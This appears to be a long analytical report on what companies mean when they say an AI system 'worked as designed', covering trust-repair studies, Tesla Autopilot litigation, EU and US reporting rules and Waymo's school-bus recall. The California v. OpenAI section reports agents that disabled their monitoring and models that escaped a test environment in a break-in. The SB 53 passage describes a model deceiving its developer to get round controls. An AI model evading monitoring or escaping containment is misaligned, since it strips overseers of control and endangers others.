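A company that denies a malfunction is mostly denying a failure of competence. If its audience reacts as these students did, the company would do better to admit a real malfunction at once, because people would judge it harshly if it denied one and an investigator later found it. But most AI incidents never get a public investigation, so a company may reasonably expect that nobody will contradict it.

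Claiming that a system worked as designed can also turn a question of competence into one of integrity. This would have happened if Meta had defended a flirtatious chatbot by citing its guidelines. In Kim and colleagues' study, people judged an accountant who filed an incorrect tax return very differently depending on whether she had meant to file it that way. Someone who says a system did what its designers intended may therefore be choosing the more damaging explanation.

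People may not judge companies exactly as they judge individuals. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, gave 282 students in Sweden news articles about a fictional energy company accused of bribery. When the evidence was weak, the students rated the company's integrity at 3.59 out of 7 after a denial and 2.44 after an apology. When the articles included hidden-camera footage of a bribe, the ratings were 3.16 and 2.43, but denial and apology now had similar effects on the company's perceived ability and on students' willingness to trust it.

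This is consistent with the result for the accountant. The students rated the stronger evidence at only 4.84 out of 7, so many probably still had doubts, whereas Kim and colleagues gave participants an official verdict. In the first weeks after an AI incident, outsiders usually have evidence more like the footage, and a company can still deny a fault with some success.

Other experiments on organisations give mixed results. In *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* (368 participants), an apology raised trust because people found it more credible than an excuse or a refusal, but it also lowered trust in another way. *An Empirical Examination Of Organisational Trust Recovery* compared six approaches and found apology and denial the most effective.

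Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, tested how people react when someone accused of wrongdoing neither confirms nor denies the accusation. In two laboratory studies with participants from two countries, this silence was a poor response to both kinds of failure. It shares the weaknesses of an apology, which does not dispel suspicion of guilt, and a denial, which does not promise improvement. A conformance claim could therefore serve a company worse than an apology but better than "no comment".

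### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of the experiments above gave people a company's statement that its system had worked as designed. Most measured immediate reactions, and their participants were mainly students and people recruited online. Compared with these participants, regulators may know more and have powers to investigate, and victims have more at stake. Srinivasan and Abi also left out repeated errors and disasters that killed dozens of people.

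A direct test could use one incident, in which a school's gun detector mistakes an umbrella for a rifle and police handcuff a pupil. Each participant would read one of four statements from the developer. All four would begin with the same sentence of regret, and none would promise a fix, so that neither sympathy nor repairs could explain the results. They would continue as follows:

1. "We have no further comment."
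2. "The system malfunctioned."
3. "The system worked as designed."
4. "The system worked as designed. It flags anything shaped like a gun, and most of its alerts are false, so staff must check each picture before calling the police."

Participants would divide 100 points of blame among the developer, the school, its staff and the police. They would estimate how many of 100 schools with the same detector will have a similar incident within a year. They would vote on whether the school should pay for an independent inquiry out of its own budget, so that supporting one has a cost.

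With about 250 people per statement, or 1,000 in all, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two statements. Many of the participants should be parents of pupils at schools that use such detectors. A smaller group of school inspectors could answer the same questions, since inspectors may decide whether an inquiry happens. Researchers would have to interview victims of real incidents to learn how they react.

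Two weeks later, the same participants would read an investigator's report. Half of them, chosen at random, would read that a faulty software update was to blame, which contradicts the third and fourth statements. The other half would read that the software had met its specification, which contradicts the second. Participants would then answer the earlier questions again and rate the developer's honesty. If 750 returned, each of the eight groups would have about 94 people, enough to detect a difference of around 0.4 standard deviations. The drop in the accountant's perceived integrity was several times that size.

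The claim reduces concern if people who read the third statement expect fewer future incidents than people who read the first, and are less likely to vote for an inquiry. If they only blame the developer less, the claim protects the company without making them feel safer. The fourth statement might increase concern, because it reveals that most alerts are false. A developer that explains its design honestly could then lose some public confidence, but it would also give parents a good reason to ask who checks the pictures.

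## Court records and reporting rules: when conformance excuses and when it does not

A developer that wants to explain its design honestly also has to consider how a jury will interpret the explanation. In an American lawsuit over a harmful product, proof that a system worked as designed can defeat one kind of claim and help to prove another. Outsiders may learn of the harm only if a rule requires it to be reported, and some rules exempt certain events if nothing malfunctioned.

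### Defective units and defective designs

US lawyers divide product defects into three types. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as when one bottle in a batch leaves the factory cracked. It has a design defect if the design itself is unreasonably dangerous, as when a company makes all its bottles too thin to hold the pressure. The third type is an inadequate warning.

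A company that shows a bottle matched its drawings rebuts the claim of a manufacturing defect. But it also confirms that it intended the glass to be that thin, so anyone claiming a design defect no longer has to prove that intent.

Florida's courts use two tests for a design defect, and neither depends on whether the product worked as its maker intended. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

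Manufacturing defects are also rarer in software than malfunctions are. Florida courts limit them to faults in a particular item, as opposed to a whole product line. If a programmer's mistake reaches every car through the same update, an engineer would call the result a malfunction, but it is not a manufacturing defect under this definition. A company can therefore defeat a manufacturing-defect claim without showing that its code was free of errors.

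### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot steering. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

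Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which of their claims a jury would hear, in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not sound an alert or apply its emergency brakes. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's limit of 45 mph on that road. More than a minute before the crash, the car had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake, and it then "continued to steer while Mr. McGee pushed the accelerator pedal, as designed".

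The plaintiffs used those last two words in their own statement of facts because they wanted the jury to know that the car was meant to keep steering while a driver overrode its speed limit and looked away from the road.

Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because nothing in the record suggested that McGee's Autopilot "deviated from Tesla's intended design". The plaintiffs had asked her to leave the question open, arguing that experts had not settled whether mistakes in developing AI are manufacturing or design defects. She called the argument "specious". She also dismissed a negligent misrepresentation claim.

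The judge sent the design claim to the jury. Tesla had argued that its emergency braking and collision warnings were designed only to prevent collisions with a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not with the side of a parked one. This argument described the specification but did not defend it, so Tesla added that no other car of 2019 would have stopped either. The plaintiffs focused on other parts of the design. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, was for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane rural road. The plaintiffs also said that the car monitored drivers poorly. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car shut off Autopilot because he was inattentive. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot.

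Tesla had introduced this lockout after Joshua Brown's death near Williston. McGee's habit shows that it did little to restrain a driver who was willing to stop for a moment. NHTSA had identified no defect in 2017, but the plaintiffs later cited it, among other authorities, to argue that Autopilot made drivers complacent.

Bloom also let the claim about warnings proceed, though McGee admitted he had never read the manual. In Florida, a driver who ignores a warning usually cannot blame its wording. But the plaintiffs' expert said the manual, which drivers opened on the car's touchscreen, was hard to access. Bloom left it to the jury to decide whether that was Tesla's fault. She held that the dashboard messages were closer to instructions than warnings, because they told drivers to hold the wheel without saying what could happen if they did not.

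Tesla replied that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the question was instead whether people knew the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and McGee had testified that he thought of it as a "copilot" that would "avoid crashes". The car was never designed to brake for a parked vehicle across its path, but that fact does not answer this claim, because it is the limitation drivers needed to hear about.

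#### The verdict and the arithmetic of blame

At the trial, Tesla said that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and that a distracted driver had caused it (Fortune, 2025). In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company, for a total of about $243 million. Some early headlines gave a figure of $329 million, which includes McGee's share of the compensation.

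Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee deserved sole blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". She refused in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she said the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

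Blaming the driver still reduced Tesla's compensatory damages, by $1.29 million for each percentage point of fault that the jury assigned to McGee. The same argument can defeat the claim entirely when the driver is the one suing. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and that in most states a driver with McGee's share of the fault would have collected nothing. Tesla had also won two product liability trials over Autopilot in California in 2023.

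#### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, where its supporters filed briefs in July 2026. The longest argument is in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined. The groups say the plaintiffs faulted the car for lacking three technologies that were not standard in 2019: software that restricts Autopilot to suitable roads, a camera that watches the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They add that such braking might make a car stop for threats that do not exist and get hit from behind.

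On the first technology, the plaintiffs could point to General Motors, which already restricted its Super Cruise system to suitable roads. The evidence of what consumers expected is weaker than either side suggests. McGee believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle, but in Tesla's own survey, only about 7% of respondents thought the name "Autopilot" meant that the car could drive itself.

The Chamber's argument about incentives is harder to dismiss. Nobody claimed that every 2019 car needed the three technologies. If McGee had crashed after dropping his phone in a Tesla without driver assistance, the company would probably have owed nothing. The Chamber calls the liability an "innovation tax" on companies that add a safety feature without adding every safeguard around it. The plaintiffs reply that Autopilot changed how McGee drove by giving him a reason to think he could look away. Their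 expert, Mary Cummings, conceded that nobody could know whether he would have reached for the phone without Autopilot. Bloom ruled that the plaintiffs did not have to rule out that he would have in order to put their case to a jury.

Conformance may help Tesla most with the punitive damages, but there it means meeting standards set by others. In another Florida case, over the death of Jeremy Banner, a trial judge found "reasonable evidence" that Elon Musk and other managers knew Autopilot was defective, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023). The Chamber says a state appeals court rejected punitive damages in that case in 2025 because Autopilot met industry and regulatory standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. A company that can show it followed the accepted rules is harder to portray as reckless, even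 if the rules were too weak.

The two sides also disagree about how to calculate the limit on punitive damages, which Florida generally caps at three times the compensation. Bloom tripled the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. The Chamber would triple only Tesla's share, which allows about $128 million and would cut the award by $72 million. It notes that under Bloom's method, a company with 1% of the fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages.

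### Why lawyers still like the phrase

Companies keep saying that their products worked as designed, even though this can help to prove a design defect. One reason is that it defeats a manufacturing defect claim, as it did in *Benavides*. Another is that it directs attention to the user. WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, describes Tesla's task at the trial as keeping jurors focused on the driver's admitted distraction and showing that misuse, not the car's design, had caused the crash.

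Under the rules of evidence in US federal courts, plaintiffs can generally quote a company's own statements against it. But they generally cannot use a repair the company made after an accident to prove that the product was defective, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. A company therefore runs less legal risk by fixing a product than by admitting that it needed fixing. Amazon's statement about Kiro, which combined a denial with new safeguards, is consistent with careful legal advice.

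The phrase is much less useful outside product liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal ruled against the airline without knowing what kind of chatbot it used.

### California v. OpenAI

A company gains no immunity by saying that its system did *not* behave as intended. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had called the attack "unprecedented", but his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls it "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, without the protections it puts on its public products, and that it ignored or missed signs of trouble for weeks. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction.

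Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the court need not decide whether the models had a manufacturing or a design defect. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general instead included strict liability and negligence claims in a suit over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land (2026).

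OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He described "an extensive and transparent effort" since the incident, including technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and the new framework for reporting misalignment (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

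Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own disclosure in October that its agents had disabled monitoring, and a research report it published the next month on why more capable models are harder to supervise. He also accuses the company of misrepresentation and a lack of transparency, and CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the suit accuses it of stonewalling state investigations. A state can hardly ignore a published admission, but other companies' lawyers will notice that OpenAI's disclosures ended up in a complaint, and some will advise their clients to disclose less.

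### The EU's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. American law has several tests for defects, but the directive applies this single test, and a product can fail it even if it matches its design.

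Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to learn after sale. According to the directive's preamble, foreseeable misuse may include a machine operator's lapse of concentration, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe merely by listing its dangers. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects caused by software updates under their control, or by their failure to supply an update that safety requires.

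Denying a malfunction will still help companies somewhat in Europe. If a claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer rebuts this. Without a malfunction, the claimant has more to prove, though courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases. Manufacturers can also defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

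Under the directive, a driver's negligence does not reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured bystander, although the manufacturer may seek a contribution from the driver. A European court that found Autopilot defective on the facts of *Benavides* could therefore order Tesla to pay all of the compensation, instead of the third it owed in Florida, but would not award punitive damages under the directive.

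The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. A purely financial loss like Moffatt's falls outside it. Chatbots raise a harder question, because the preamble also says that information is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether a dangerous answer is a fault in the software or only bad information.

### What has to be reported

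Most AI incidents never reach a court, so the public record depends heavily on what companies must report. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general US duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model before it causes concrete harm, though particular laws fill some of the gap.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires reports about medical devices under a regulation whose definitions are in section 803.3. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". NHTSA has a standing order on crashes involving automated driving, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "critical safety incidents" at developers of the most advanced models. They treat a system that worked as designed differently:

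| Rule | What triggers a report | Must the company report harm from a conforming system? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, section 803.3 | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | Yes for death or serious injury; no for a lesser harm or a near miss |
| EU AI Act | An incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | Yes, if the harm is on the list |
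| NHTSA's order | A crash of a listed kind, if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | One of four kinds of incident, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Only if it fits one of the four, and most harms would not |

Under the FDA's rule for manufacturers, either serious harm or a malfunction can trigger a report. When someone dies or is seriously injured, the manufacturer must consider whether its device contributed in any way, including through poor design, labelling or user error. It cannot withhold a report on the grounds that the device worked as designed. For less serious events, the trigger is a malfunction, which the FDA defines as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended.

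Suppose the label on a device that reads chest scans says it finds 90% of tumours. The device misses one, but a radiologist notices the tumour the same afternoon and the patient comes to no harm. The manufacturer can reasonably say that the device did not malfunction, because its label allows for such misses. The manufacturer then has nothing to report, although the next radiologist may be less careful. Near misses are often the least harmful warnings an engineer gets, and under this rule a conformance claim can keep them out of the record.

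The AI Act's reporting duty covers an "incident" as well as a "malfunctioning", so a provider cannot avoid a report by showing that nothing broke. It must report once it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that blames the user may conclude that there is no link, but harm the system causes indirectly also counts. The duties on high-risk systems have not started. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

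NHTSA's order leaves the least room for argument because a company doesn't have to decide what caused a crash before reporting it. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, reportable crashes include those in which someone dies, goes to hospital or is struck while walking or cycling. McGee's crash happened before the order existed, but it shows why the order counts systems that were in use within 30 seconds before a crash. His Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact, so a rule that counted only systems running at impact would have missed it. The order's weakness is that it covers only crashes, so Waymo would not have had to report the cars that stood still during San Francisco's blackout unless something hit them. Companies can also ask NHTSA to leave out of the published data their description of the crash and whether the car was within its operating conditions.

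SB 53 has a far higher threshold for reporting. It covers four kinds of incident. The first three are loss of control, theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test meant to provoke it doesn't count. OpenAI's agents that disabled their monitoring might qualify. It is less clear whether the Hugging Face break-in would, since nobody was hurt. A chatbot that followed its guidelines and gave one teenager lethal advice would fit none of the four. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt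 from the state's public records law, so outsiders will mostly see anonymised summaries.

#### What device reports miss

The FDA's reporting system has run for decades and its reports are public, so it is the best place to see how well such a system works for AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined reports on about 950 devices with AI functions that the FDA had authorised between 2010 and 2023. It found fewer than 1,000 reports, nearly all about a handful of devices. Most of the other devices may be safe, but it is at least as likely that nobody recognised their errors as reportable.

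Babic and colleagues conclude that the reporting system is inadequate for assessing whether AI devices are safe and effective. It suits faults that a single event can reveal, such as a pump that stops or a wire that breaks. Babic and colleagues are more concerned about gradual or statistical problems. A hospital's patients may come to differ from those in the training data, or the relationship between a symptom and a disease may change. An unstable model may also give very different results for two very similar patients.

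Suppose hospitals use the device that reads chest scans on 1,000 tumours a year, and it misses 100, as its label allows. After some of the hospitals buy new scanners, it misses 200 a year. It no longer meets its specification, but no single miss proves this, just as one false alarm doesn't prove that a gun detector fails to meet its own. If the misses are spread over 50 hospitals, each sees about four a year instead of two. When a doctor reports one to the FDA, the manufacturer can truthfully answer that the device is known to miss some tumours. Someone has to count all the tumours as well as the missed ones to discover the change, and a report of a single event doesn't include the total.

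## Studies of learning: whether the claim keeps organisations from correcting failures

Critics argue that an organisation is less likely to fix a system after saying that it worked as designed. Researchers do not seem to have compared what organisations repair after making this claim with what they repair after admitting a fault. The nearest evidence comes from theories of organisational learning, studies of near misses and accident rates, and two series of incidents in which similar failures happened again.

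### Correcting an action and questioning the standard

In *Organizational Learning* (1978), the management scholars Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguish two ways of correcting an error. In single-loop learning, people compare a result with a fixed standard and adjust their actions until the two match. A thermostat does this when it turns on the heating because a room is colder than its setting. In double-loop learning, people also ask whether the standard is right.

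Suppose a care home sets its thermostat to 15°C to save money, and a resident falls ill from the cold. An engineer checks the thermostat, finds that it held the room at 15°C, and reports that the heating worked as designed. The report is true, and it completes the single-loop inquiry before anyone has asked who chose 15°C, because that inquiry checks only whether the room's temperature matched the setting.

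A conformance claim can end an inquiry at this point because people can mistake the question it answers for the whole question. But the engineer could also have written that the heating worked as designed, "so the setting is too low". What happens next depends partly on whether the person who receives the report can change the setting, and whether that person would be embarrassed to do so. Argyris later described "defensive routines", habits that protect people from embarrassment and so stop them from examining its causes. He observed managers closely but did not count accidents, so his work explains how a conformance claim could block learning but not how often one does.

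### Near misses that look like successes

Organisations can also fail to learn because they don't notice that anything went wrong. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, including students and NASA staff, to judge a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission. Under time pressure, he had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the mission failed.

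Although the manager made the same decisions every time, participants rated him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and much lower after the failure.

In another exercise, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely sandstorm that had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. About three-quarters of those who knew the rover had survived earlier storms chose to drive on, compared with 13% of those who knew nothing about its past. Both groups said they understood the risk was 40%. Surviving earlier storms is some evidence that a rover is tougher than its designers think, but a rover facing that risk would get through three storms about 22% of the time by luck.

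Wording can change this reaction. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) gave people stories about hazards such as hurricanes and deep-water drilling. People took fewer precautions when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. A company that says its system worked as designed after an incident without injuries encourages people to see the incident as a disaster that did not occur, whether or not it means to.

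#### What airline records add

Findings from laboratory choices about rovers may not apply to organisations with safety departments, so Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, examined the records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Their statistical model compared each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between airlines could not explain the result. Airlines' safety improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

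The causes investigators find also seem to affect learning. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied accidents and lesser incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier errors had more varied causes later had fewer accidents, though this held mainly for specialist airlines rather than large general carriers. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that varied causes lead people to search more deeply instead of settling for a simple explanation such as blaming the pilot.

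Neither study measured what airlines told the public. Haunschild and Sullivan's result might partly reflect better investigators, who would find more kinds of cause and also prevent more accidents. *The Lessons We (Don't) Learn* (Morris and Moore, 2000) comes closer to measuring the effect of having to defend oneself. It used pilots' own reports of close calls and a flight simulator exercise. People drew more useful lessons when they considered what they themselves could have done better, and they considered this less when they had to answer to superiors in an organisation. If pilots become defensive when writing to a safety office, engineers may too when their employer has already told the press that nothing broke.

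### Crossing lorries after Williston

After Joshua Brown's death near Williston in 2016, Tesla made changes while defending its system, but for years it did not make the change investigators most wanted.

Brown's car could brake automatically only if its radar and camera agreed. In September 2016, four months after the crash, Tesla announced that radar could now act as a main sensor without the camera's confirmation. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Introduces 'Substantial Improvements' to Autopilot* (2016) reports that the company expected the updated system to recognise lorries crossing the road, piles of junk metal and "a UFO". Tesla had therefore identified the hazard and told the public that it had dealt with it.

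A year later the NTSB recommended that Tesla and other carmakers stop drivers from using such systems on roads they were not designed for. Tesla already told its drivers that Autosteer was for highways with "no cross-traffic", but the software let them use it elsewhere.

On 1 March 2019, Jeremy Banner was driving a Tesla Model 3 at 69 mph on US 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, when a lorry leaving a farm's access road crossed his lanes at about 11 mph. Neither Banner nor the car braked, the trailer sheared off the car's roof, and he died. According to the NTSB's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the collision-avoidance systems did not warn him or brake "due to the system's design limitations".

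The probable cause the NTSB gives in *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* closely resembles the one it gave for Williston. The lorry driver failed to yield, and Banner was inattentive because he relied too much on automation. Autopilot's design contributed by permitting this. The board also found that two failures to act on its earlier recommendations contributed: Tesla had not limited Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA had not developed a way to check such limits.

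Banner had switched on Autopilot only about ten seconds before the crash. Tesla's shorter intervals between hands-off warnings could hardly have helped him, because the system did not warn drivers that quickly. A limit on where Autopilot worked would have applied at once, by preventing him from switching it on. It might not have saved him, since nobody can know whether he would have watched the road without Autopilot. The 2016 radar change evidently did not protect him either. But Tesla had since begun to fit different cameras and software, so an improvement to Brown's model might not have carried over to Banner's.

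#### Six years from recommendation to recall

*Tesla's Autopilot System Was Partly to Blame for 2018 Crash* (Levin and Beene, 2019) reports that Tesla had not replied to the NTSB's recommendations two years after the board made them. The board had rated the other carmakers' responses acceptable so far. In the 2018 crash, a Tesla hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California. The car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 51 seconds of the last 13 minutes and 48 seconds. Tesla said that it had adjusted the warning intervals and that drivers were safer with Autopilot than without it.

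In October 2021 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Musk that Tesla still had not responded (Transport Topics, *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*). She complained that the company was testing more advanced software on public roads "without first addressing the very design shortcomings" behind three fatal crashes (PBS, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*).

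In another fatal crash, in July 2023, a Model Y hit a lorry turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. NHTSA describes it in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), an analysis of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. In 109 of these crashes, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of those 109, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it.

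NHTSA also found that drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". The monitoring had worked as designed, so checking it against Tesla's criteria would not have revealed that the criteria were too weak. Tesla came to a similar conclusion in December 2023, when it recalled about two million vehicles and told the agency that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

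The recall came more than six years after the NTSB's recommendation. NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether it had worked. In a later letter to Tesla, the agency noted that one part of the remedy, a simpler way of switching on Autopilot, was off by default in cars already on the road. Drivers could turn this option on or off, even while driving.

#### What the recurrence can prove

The repeated crashes do not prove that Tesla's public statements caused them. Tesla had far more cars on the road in 2023 than in 2016, so it could expect more crashes even if each car had become safer. Tesla also had a commercial reason not to limit Autopilot to certain roads, regardless of its public statements, because the limit would have made Autopilot less attractive to buyers. NHTSA's decision to close the Williston case without finding a defect may have mattered more than Tesla's statements, because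 it removed the most immediate threat of a compulsory recall.

The trial judge in the lawsuit over Banner's death ruled in 2023 that jurors could find that Elon Musk and Tesla's engineers were "acutely aware" of Autopilot's failure to detect cross traffic and had not fixed it, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). An appeal court later rejected punitive damages, explaining that Florida reserves them for negligence as serious as criminal manslaughter (*Tesla, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, 2025). It added that Tesla did not have to answer for lacking technology that it had never advertised and that "did not exist".

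That reasoning applies better to the system's inability to detect crossing traffic than to the lack of limits on where drivers could use it, since General Motors already limited its own system to suitable highways. But the court was deciding whether to punish Tesla, and it is much harder to show that a company deserves punishment than that it learned too slowly.

Tesla may also have lacked some of the information it needed. NHTSA found that the company did not know about every Autopilot crash, even severe ones. Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device had fired, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. A company that is missing data on so many crashes can sincerely believe that its system is working well.

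### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses makes a useful comparison because the company called its cars' behaviour a defect, and similar violations still followed.

The cause was a conflict between two reasonable aims. Waymo wanted its cars to stay still for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. It also wanted them to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way, and most of the fleet was using it by mid-September. Some cars that had stopped for a bus then drove on because the software treated them as blocking it.

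Waymo explained the conflict in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), though it could have told the public that these cars were making way for a bus, as designed. According to the notice, Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events, and a company committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October.

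By then, NHTSA had opened an inquiry. Its notice of 17 October, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), describes media coverage of a case in Atlanta. A car with no safety operator on board had stopped for a bus and then driven around it, close to pupils who were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that there had been other cases.

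#### The fix and the reassurance

Waymo wrote to the Austin school district on 5 November to reassure it, and began installing the fix that day. The district counted five violations after the letter, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade publication. Some of the cars involved may not have had the new software, which didn't reach the whole fleet until 17 November. Knowing that the update was incomplete would have been more useful to parents before the violations.

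The district, which had documented 19 violations, asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools when pupils were arriving or leaving. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that Waymo refused. In early December, Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, told NPR that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Michigan Public, 2025).

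Waymo and the district also described the same kind of near miss in the two ways that Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin compared. In its notice, the company stressed that no collisions had occurred and that the cars' sensors for avoiding people had kept working. The district's lawyer wrote that one car had passed a bus "while the student was still in the road". Both descriptions can be accurate, but the lawyer's gives a reader more reason to demand a pause.

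#### The January case

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils. After three other vehicles had driven past the bus, the car sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before the worker answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

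School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) claims more in its headline than the NTSB had found, since the board had not determined a probable cause. Ending the inquiry at "human error" would also leave the system's design unexamined. The car sent a question and acted on the answer, so its software may have done exactly what Waymo intended. A double-loop inquiry would examine why one mistaken reply from another state was enough to move a car that had correctly stopped. Waymo could reasonably require stronger evidence for going than for staying, because leaving too early can kill a child, while waiting for a bus delays a passenger by perhaps a minute.

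The January failure in Austin also differed from the one the recall was meant to fix. The recall changed which of two aims took priority, but in January a person gave the car false information. An engineer could therefore be right that the recall fix had worked, even though a school could also be right that the problem had returned. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo had planned to make its cars ask for confirmation less often in outages. The Austin case shows that these requests can introduce errors as well as catch them.

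#### Newer findings

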